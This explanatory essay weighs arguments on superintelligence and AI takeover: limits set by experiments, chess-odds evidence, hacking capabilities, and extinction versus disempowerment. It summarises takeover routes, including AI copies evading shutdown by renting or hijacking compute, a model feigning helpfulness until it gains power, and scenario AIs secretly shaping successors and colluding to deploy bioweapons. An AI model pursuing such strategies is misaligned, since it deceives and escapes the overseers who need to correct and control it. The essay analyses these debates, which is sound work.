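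Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so n bits can single out one of at most 2^n equally likely hypotheses. Twenty bits are enough for a million hypotheses, and the first picture contains four million bits. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will not come close to using its data efficiently.

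He also claims, more boldly, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined this claim in detail. The main difficulty is that several theories predict the same three frames. The apple may be falling because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why cleverness can't decide between them:

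odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data if A) / P(data if B)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long an AI thinks about the same frames.

Two apples side by side would not help. Newton's law gives an attraction of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a closed case to keep out draughts, and as titotal says, nobody performs such an experiment by accident.

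Relativity is harder still to detect. Its corrections to the Earth's gravity are about one part in a billion, so its predictions for a one-metre fall differ from Newton's by about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Astronomers first saw the difference in the orbit of Mercury, after many years of careful telescope records.

Yudkowsky's defenders can appeal to simplicity. A program that simulates general relativity might fit into a kilobyte, and a single image can contain megabytes, so few programs that short will match a video. But "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" is a shorter program, and it matches the apple just as well. General relativity also requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in view, so simplicity favours the wrong theory here. This objection would not apply to a longer video that happened to show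 the Moon and the tides.

Yudkowsky's literal claim is only that relativity would be on the list of candidates. This may well be true, but an engineer can't rely on a theory just because it is on a list. The list is still valuable, because it shows which experiments to do. Suppose an AI has 1,024 equally likely theories and can run experiments with yes-or-no results. Testing the theories one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment splits the remaining theories in half, ten are enough, and no AI, however intelligent, could need fewer on average.

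Instruments that record more detail return far more than one bit, though much of their output repeats what the scientist already knows. titotal asks what frame 2,001 of the apple's fall could add to the first 2,000. He concedes that an AI with the same information could have found the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did, but denies that it could have done so without the experiments.

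### Could an AI repeat Einstein's discovery?

Einstein's work partly supports Yudkowsky's view. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity from patterns in data, so he had to invent an explanation first and then derive its consequences. If one man could do this mostly by thinking, existing data may be enough to reach other theories that nobody has thought of.

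Zahavy accepts that language models are good at recognising patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but he considers them structurally incapable of making the jump to a new explanation.

Researchers have tried to test this. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a language model that an independent researcher trained only on material from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model data on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system.

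These results are evidence against the idea that today's methods find deep laws automatically. They are weaker evidence about the leading models, because far less text survives from before 1900 than those models are trained on. Researchers can't run the same test on a leading model, because its training text already covers relativity.

### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more practical account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked what would still slow down a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and named five things:

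- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals grow at a fixed rate, and a long experiment may have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic or too intricate to predict well.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, trial procedures and people's habits slow down the use of new technology.
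- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei's view lies between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He thinks these limits will constrain AI heavily at first, but that AI will gradually get around most of them, for instance by designing better experiments. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He argued that clinical trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, whereas regulators approved the very effective mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within a year.

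A simple calculation shows how much depends on the trials. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend two thinking and eight waiting for trials that they run one after another. If thinking becomes s times faster and the project needs only a fraction f of the trials, it takes

total time = 2/s + 8f years

| Thinking speed | Trials needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | All | 10 years |
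| 100 times human | All | 8.02 years |
| 10,000 times human | All | 8.0002 years |
| 100 times human | Half | 4.02 years |
| 100 times human | One in eight | 1.02 years |

Kelly is right about speed. Making thought 100 times faster saves just under two years, and making it 100 times faster again saves about a week. Halving the number of trials saves another four years. To achieve the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects, an AI would have to eliminate nearly nine-tenths of the waiting.

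An AI could also run trials in parallel. Suppose the eight years consist of eight one-year trials with two possible outcomes each, and each result decides which trial comes next. The AI could start every trial it might need at once and finish in about a year, but it would have to run 255 trials instead of eight.

### Mathematics and proteins

Thought alone can achieve the most in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In May of that year, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual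 advance, though one that drew on ideas already in the literature.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They don't refute Kelly, though, because mathematicians can find out whether a proof works by checking it, which a computer can do in hours or less. In terms of the ten-year project, mathematics is almost all thinking, with very little waiting.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers working with fixed rules or clean data can make discoveries, including some that people could not. But he sees deciding what counts as data, and collecting it, as a different job. Collins points out that BACON, a program that enthusiasts in the 1980s said had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, had received figures that already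 fitted those laws.

Protein structure is an intermediate case. AlphaFold, an AI system that overtook human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Its developers also needed new measurements to show that its predictions were right. It has since predicted about 200 million structures, more than a thousand for each one in its training data. The experiments it learned from were indispensable, but they were already complete, and a good enough model could get far more out of them than the people who did them.

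### Choosing experiments well

If trials are the bottleneck, an AI's skill at choosing them matters more than its speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research. It set eight new problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and split the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the Researcher's programming skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

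Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The study measured skill by how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given score. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

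Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The 24 experts were spread over eight problems, so the best expert on each was typically the best of about three people. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

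An AI that used the ten-year project's trials as efficiently would finish it in about three and a half years. But these experiments suited machines unusually well, because they ran on one chip and returned a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model's efficiency roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. A leading model that Jaffe and Sherburn compared with these experts rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

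Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions had one either, so this result counts less against the models than it seems to.

In another test, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' error is about halfway between that of a naive guess, that the score will be the same as last time, and the smallest error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, so in this narrow setting AI is learning to do without some experiments, after training on the results of a great many others.

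TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Models do worse at a related task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where they pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time.

### What expertise requires

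Research on human experts also suggests that thought needs feedback. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews this research to judge how far AI could surpass people. Experts rely on detailed mental models to recognise a situation and notice when something is wrong. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because the kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about.

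People build such models through practice, which works only if they find out how well they did. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become skilled because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform poorly, and in some fields like these, veterans are hardly better than novices.

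Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence and might do so quickly. This seems right, but his evidence also suggests that an AI would find progress hardest in fields where feedback is slow or misleading, because more thinking can't make up for poor feedback.

### How much protection do experiments give?

The need for experiments would hinder an AI that wanted to take over. Testing a new weapon takes time, during which people might discover the plan or build defences. It also requires materials, machines and workspace, and obtaining them leaves a record of orders and bills. People own the laboratories, so they can refuse the work or shut it down. An AI that tried to save time by running 255 trials at once, instead of eight one after another, would be far easier to notice.

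Yudkowsky's story shows how an AI might get round this. The humans in it persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, where they read physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. They send orders to laboratories that make the aliens' equivalent of proteins, and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix the vials. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, and the whole operation takes three alien days. The plan still depends on laboratories, but these belong to aliens who don't know what they are making. The least plausible step is that the machines work the first time. The humans had practised only in simulation, which wouldn't be enough unless they understood the aliens' chemistry almost perfectly.

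Human constraints would also restrict a hostile AI less than an honest one. It could skip the ethics committee and the years of safety testing, since a weapon doesn't have to be safe for patients, but it couldn't make cells grow faster.

An AI would not always need a secret laboratory, because many people would willingly run its experiments. A drug company that asks an AI for cures will test what it proposes, and some of what the AI learns about how a virus enters cells could help with a weapon as well as a vaccine. According to 张, research teams are also building systems in which AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out. By the time such an AI turned against people, many of the slow experiments it needed might already be done.

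The protection also varies by field. It is strongest against unfamiliar physical technology, such as the tiny machines in the story, and weaker against weapons that people have already developed and tested. It is weakest against hacking, because an AI can try an attack on its own copy of a program thousands of times an hour without anyone outside seeing it fail.

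## Could a superintelligent AI take control, and would people die out?

A takeover means one or more AI systems gaining decisive control over the world against human wishes. Skill at hacking, science or persuasion would help an AI do this, but people would start with control of all the armies, factories and power stations. No such contest has happened, so both sides of the debate argue from cases in which a cleverer or better equipped party faced a weaker one.

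### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

The most common analogy is that people dominate chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than people would dominate people. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in his book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of culture rather than any increase in innate intelligence. The Industrial Revolution also greatly increased human power without making people innately more intelligent.

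Chapman is right that intelligence didn't bring power by itself. But chimpanzees had just as much time and accumulated very little culture, so human brains were probably necessary for it, even if they weren't sufficient. If Grace is right that an AI would absorb shared knowledge better than people do, it also wouldn't have to wait as long for power as humans did. The analogy doesn't help us judge how easily an AI could get the money and legal rights that Grace thinks people could withhold.

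The European conquests are a closer match because the conquerors arrived with few people and little equipment. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2020 essay that these conquests are precedents for an AI takeover because small groups with moderately better technology and more experience of conquest defeated populations of millions.

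Both conquerors had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought alongside Cortés, smallpox killed much of the capital's population during the war, and Pizarro reached an empire just emerging from civil war. Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease, but he did not take the great empires inland. There is also no reason to think the Europeans were more intelligent than the people they conquered. These cases are good evidence that a small force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions, but they provide little evidence about what intelligence alone can do.

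### Chess without a rook

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. In chess we can measure how far skill makes up for weaker forces, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. The essay puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale, compared with about 2500 for a typical grandmaster. It estimates that AlphaZero would play at only about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily.

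Volunteers have since tested the idea with versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that they adapted to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest in which the engine gave up a rook in 31 games. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved at blitz speed. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166. From these and other games, the organisers estimated how strong a human has to be for an even match:

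| Missing piece | Time for each player | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes | About 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes | About 2400 |
| Rook | 3 minutes | About 2900 |
| Queen | 3 minutes | Nearly 2400 |

The standard Elo formula turns these ratings into expected scores. If R is the player's rating and B is the rating for an even match, the player can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − R)/400))

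In slow games against the engine without its rook, B is about 2400. A player rated 2800 should therefore score about 91%, and one rated 2000 about 9%.

The essay's estimate of 1500 was far too low for fast games but may be closer for slow ones. At rook odds, the extra time was worth about 600 points to human players, once the organisers allowed for ratings. If it helps as much at queen odds, a player rated about 1800 would have an even match, and a grandmaster would still win easily.

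In another challenge, the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online results may overstate the engine's strength, but the Jerusalem players were playing for prize money.

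So skill can offset a large handicap, but how large depends heavily on how long people have to think. An AI would have its best chance in a conflict that moved too fast for people to deliberate. The people who won in Jerusalem generally simplified the game, while the engine kept it complicated until its opponent made a mistake. Nobody with an accuracy score below 97% won. In the real world, people might simplify matters by cutting off an AI's computers.

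We can't learn from chess how large a handicap an AI would face in the world, and chess has no equivalent of paying an opponent's supporters to change sides. Commenters on the essay pointed out that superhuman play seems to give a larger advantage in richer games, increasing from noughts and crosses through chess to Go. If so, an AI might be able to overcome a larger handicap in politics or war than in chess.

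### Routes from intelligence to power

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues that a takeover would not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, but no better than a skilled person. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

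The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. They could also break into computer systems, or recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Karnofsky thinks that a large enough group of AIs would find somewhere to run that people could not easily shut down, perhaps on property that human helpers owned on paper. From there, the group could build up the means to overpower the rest of the world. He compares this to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

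Karnofsky's argument is strongest where it relies on the number of AIs. Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds working together at all hours would be formidable, so the argument doesn't depend on how far intelligence can grow. But at first all the copies would run on computers that their developer owned and could turn off. They would also have to share a goal and keep their cooperation secret while they grew. Karnofsky deliberately assumes in this essay that the AIs are hostile and coordinated, so he estimates what they could do if they tried, not how likely they are to try.

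*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how an AI takeover might begin. A fictional company runs 300,000 copies of a model that thinks about 50 times faster than a person. The model secretly designs its successor to share its own goals. Staff find evidence of this, but the company's leaders carry on because they fear that a Chinese rival will catch up. Companies and governments then put the successor in charge of research, robot factories and military planning. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the company slows down, replaces the suspect model and keeps control of the next ones.

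Such a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written, since every added detail makes it less probable. Its main mechanism is more plausible than the details, because people hand the factories over and the AI doesn't have to seize them. They do this through a series of decisions that each look sensible, because they are afraid of losing a race.

### Breaking into computers

Hacking is the route to control with the most evidence so far. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models can exploit known flaws in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5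 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, software that has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

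*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. However, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This matters for a takeover because military networks and power grids presumably have more defenders than a test network does.

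Anthropic's Dario Amodei nevertheless thinks the danger is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He had in mind a persistent botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers prompted the warning. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

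Several specialists disagreed in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the July agents did what their training rewarded, on a test system with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the attack negligence. Both may be right about the cause, but this is not very reassuring, because lax security and badly chosen rewards will still exist when models are more capable. A better objection is that the internet is too fragmented for any one program to control all of it.

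An attack that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a disaster, but people would recover from it, since that is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, describes how such an attack might lead to something worse. An AI that rented or hijacked computers elsewhere would no longer depend on its developer, so the developer could not switch it off. It could then spread further and find ways to get money.

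### Authority that people hand over

People already give AI agents access that the agents would otherwise have to steal. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots personal agents to customers who pay $20 a month. The agents can send email and buy things through accounts the customer connects. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a similar agent in a month and a half. Most have probably delegated nothing more important than their shopping, but millions gave software access to their accounts within weeks.

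People are handing professional decisions to AI more slowly. In October, Utah began to let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a sample each week.

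This is a sensible way to catch an AI that makes mistakes, but it would be much less useful against one that behaved well until it had enough power to stop behaving well. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggests that in many ways the best strategy for such an AI would be to do nothing except be as helpful and honest as possible, and never give anyone a reason for suspicion. People would then choose to put it in charge of more and more, and to make it more capable.

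International rivalry adds to the pressure to delegate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. They consider the loss of human control a third danger of the race, besides falling behind and starting a war. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who is more hopeful and thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

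People can take back decisions they have delegated to AI as long as they keep the means to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. If prescribing software fails, a patient can still see a doctor, provided there are still doctors who know how to prescribe.

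### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They argue that people have become powerful mainly through technology, and that AI is more technology for people to use. On this view, an AI's power depends on what its owners allow it to do. Companies already limit what employees and software can do on their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to limit AI in the same way, through restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect people to trust an AI with important roles only after it has worked well in minor ones.

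All this would make a takeover harder, and people can do it without solving the problem of giving an AI the right goals. Utah's scheme follows almost exactly the pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But their argument assumes that the limits hold, and hacking is a way around them. Their argument also assumes that good behaviour in minor roles predicts good behaviour in important ones, which Karnofsky's patient AI would exploit.

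In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote another essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They don't assume this would lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations, which change slowly. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

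The possibility of automated research makes their position harder to defend, especially against the takeover argument. A hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but an AI company that uses its own models on its own computers to build the next ones needs hardly anyone else's cooperation. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold back those models' abilities, but it would limit how many factories, weapons and officials they could reach, which would give the world more time to respond. Amodei (2026) makes the related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

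### Would rival AIs protect people?

Since a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that no single AI is likely to pull far ahead of all the others. Economic growth comes from a huge number of innovations that spread from one group to another, so a small part of the world rarely grows much faster than the rest for long. He expects a future with billions of competing AIs, which would find it hard to conspire.

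The speed of growth affects how long others would have to respond. Suppose one company and its AIs produce 0.1% of the world's output. To overtake everyone else combined, they would have to grow about a thousandfold relative to the rest, which takes ten doublings. If their output doubled every year while everyone else's doubled every 15 years, this would take almost 11 years, long enough for others to copy or stop them. If their output doubled every two months, it would take about 20 months. Hanson thinks a future economy of machine minds could double that fast, but he expects the whole economy to do so together.

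Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that a balance of power among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs were on their side. If AIs in general had goals that conflicted with human ones and were willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome would depend on their total strength compared with that of people. He is more hopeful in the 80,000 Hours interview. He guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AIs from different companies, and he suggests that responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

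Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check depends on how similar they are. A million copies of one model would probably share the same flaws, so they would be a poor check on each other. Models from different companies would be a better check, but those companies use similar methods and data, so their models may share flaws too. Rivalry can also harm the weaker party. The Aztecs' enemies joined Cortés to defeat the Aztecs, and both sides ended up as subjects of Spain.

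Hanson is also optimistic because he thinks AIs would need laws and property rights to deal with one another. He compares people to retirees, whom younger workers could easily rob but don't, because an attack on retirees' property would threaten everyone else's. This argument doesn't require AIs to be kind, but property rights have often covered only those who could defend themselves. European colonists respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there, and their own legal system survived. AIs might likewise keep laws among themselves that left people out.

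### Diminishing returns to intelligence

The writer Richard Hanania doubts that a large advantage in intelligence would bring an equally large advantage in power. He argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, as AI Impacts suggested for chaotic situations. If that is true of the skills a takeover requires, an AI could be far more intelligent than people but only somewhat better at achieving its goals.

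This is very plausible for many tasks. No amount of intelligence makes concrete set much faster, for example. But the outcome of a contest depends on how much better one side is than the other. Chess engines gain less and less from each doubling of their computing time, yet the stronger engine still usually wins. Under the Elo formula, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Small advantages can also add up when a contest has many rounds and the winner of each starts the next with more resources.

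Diminishing returns to intelligence are therefore evidence against a takeover mainly where physical processes limit what an AI can do, as when it has to build factories or wait for experiments. They matter less in hacking, where an attacker has to outdo a defender. But even there, the result also depends on other advantages, and people would start with far more of those.

### Would losing control mean extinction?

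Killing everyone is much harder than taking control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive or recover would fail.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND examined three ways an AI might try to cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate changes to the climate. They did not find it plausible that nuclear war would kill everyone. They could not rule out the other two, though an AI would face severe obstacles in both. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive.

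They concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three cases unless someone deliberately set out to cause it. An AI trying to cause it would have to control important physical systems, win people's help or deceive them, and keep itself running after its human maintainers were dead. The last condition is especially hard to meet now, because people mine the materials, repair the power lines and make the chips that every AI depends on. An AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working, so one with long-term goals would have good reason to wait until robots could do this work.

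The study is good evidence that extinction would be neither quick nor easy. It is weaker evidence about what could happen after a takeover, when nobody could resist and the AI could take as long as it needed. MIRI also argues that waste heat from an AI's industry might make the planet uninhabitable, which could happen without the AI intending it. And a superintelligence might find a method that the three researchers didn't consider, although we can't infer from that possibility how likely such a method is.

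An AI in control might have no reason to kill everyone. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving people alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI that cared even slightly about people might therefore spare them. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so some concern for people could plausibly survive in them.

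Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in a 2024 essay with the example of Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is about $77, and he won't send that to a stranger just because he can easily afford it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare humanity only because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument relies on the AI caring a little, and plenty of rich people do give small parts of their fortunes to causes that don't benefit them. Sparing people would also take a larger share of the AI's resources at the beginning, because Earth would be its only source of material until it could use the rest of the solar system. During that time, people might also still be able to build a rival. So the most dangerous time for people would probably be soon after the AI could do without them.

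### Survival without control

People might survive a takeover but lose all say over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent human disempowerment if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and they note that it could happen even to prosperous people. Chimpanzees are in a similar position today, since their survival depends largely on human decisions that they have no part in.

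Disempowerment also requires fewer steps than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path in which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence over the results, and finally have no practical way to take the decisions back. This requires no battle or disaster, and there may be no single moment when anyone could have seen control slipping away. The weakest part of this path is the claim that the loss would be permanent, because people have often recovered power that seemed gone for good.

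Mexico became independent 300 years after Cortés conquered the Aztecs, and most other European colonies have also become independent. But colonial rulers depended on the people they ruled for labour, taxes and often soldiers, so those people could make colonial rule too hard to maintain by refusing to cooperate. An AI that ran its own mines, power stations and factories would not need human cooperation, so a general strike would not harm it.

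## Can the extinction claim be tested in advance?

If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to confirm the prediction. Humanity's survival so far is little evidence either way. Yudkowsky, Pinker and Hanson disagree widely about AI, but all of them would have expected people to survive until now, because no AI has yet been capable of a takeover.

Good behaviour by AI is just as hard to interpret. In Pinker's account of the AI 2027 scenario, the AI provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty before it attacks, so until then people see exactly what an optimist would predict.

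Forecasts with dates are easier to check, but still hard to refute. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance of a disaster within a year at "maybe 20%". He meant that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, by killing or enslaving them or through side effects such as a major war. Suppose someone gives equal weight to this forecast and a sceptic's forecast of zero. After a year without such a disaster, the weight on Shlegeris's forecast should fall only from 50% to 44%, because he also thought that outcome was likelier.

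### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count decisively against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction claim fails this test. They ask that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals predict something about the weaker systems that already exist, and they don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs.

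Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and that these users rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence about a chatbot's goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would justify suspecting that any coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is a poisoner.

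The cookie comparison is unfair in one respect, because people know from long experience that colleagues almost never poison each other, but have no such experience with AI systems that could take over. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory is worthless as a guide if its supporters count unfriendly behaviour as confirmation and dismiss friendly behaviour as pretence.

The best way to test the extinction claim in advance is to test its premises separately. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to extinction into steps and argue that each needs its own evidence, since support for one step does not establish the rest. Some of this testing has already happened. In 2023, as Alexander recalls, Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but the time horizons METR measures have since grown exponentially. MIRI holds that developers can neither give an AI a chosen goal nor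 verify that it has that goal. A method that reliably did both would refute this view and remove one of the main reasons to expect misalignment.

Some defenders add that a prediction can be tested only against a rival that predicts something different. People who warned about general, goal-directed AI did better than those who thought it impossible in their lifetimes. They have not done better than people who expected the same AI but thought humanity would survive it, because the two groups disagree only about survival. The optimists' prediction is no better tested by this standard. That is a fair point, but it means that nobody's forecasting record so far can settle whether humanity would survive, which is the most important part of the dispute.

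### Setting fire to the atmosphere

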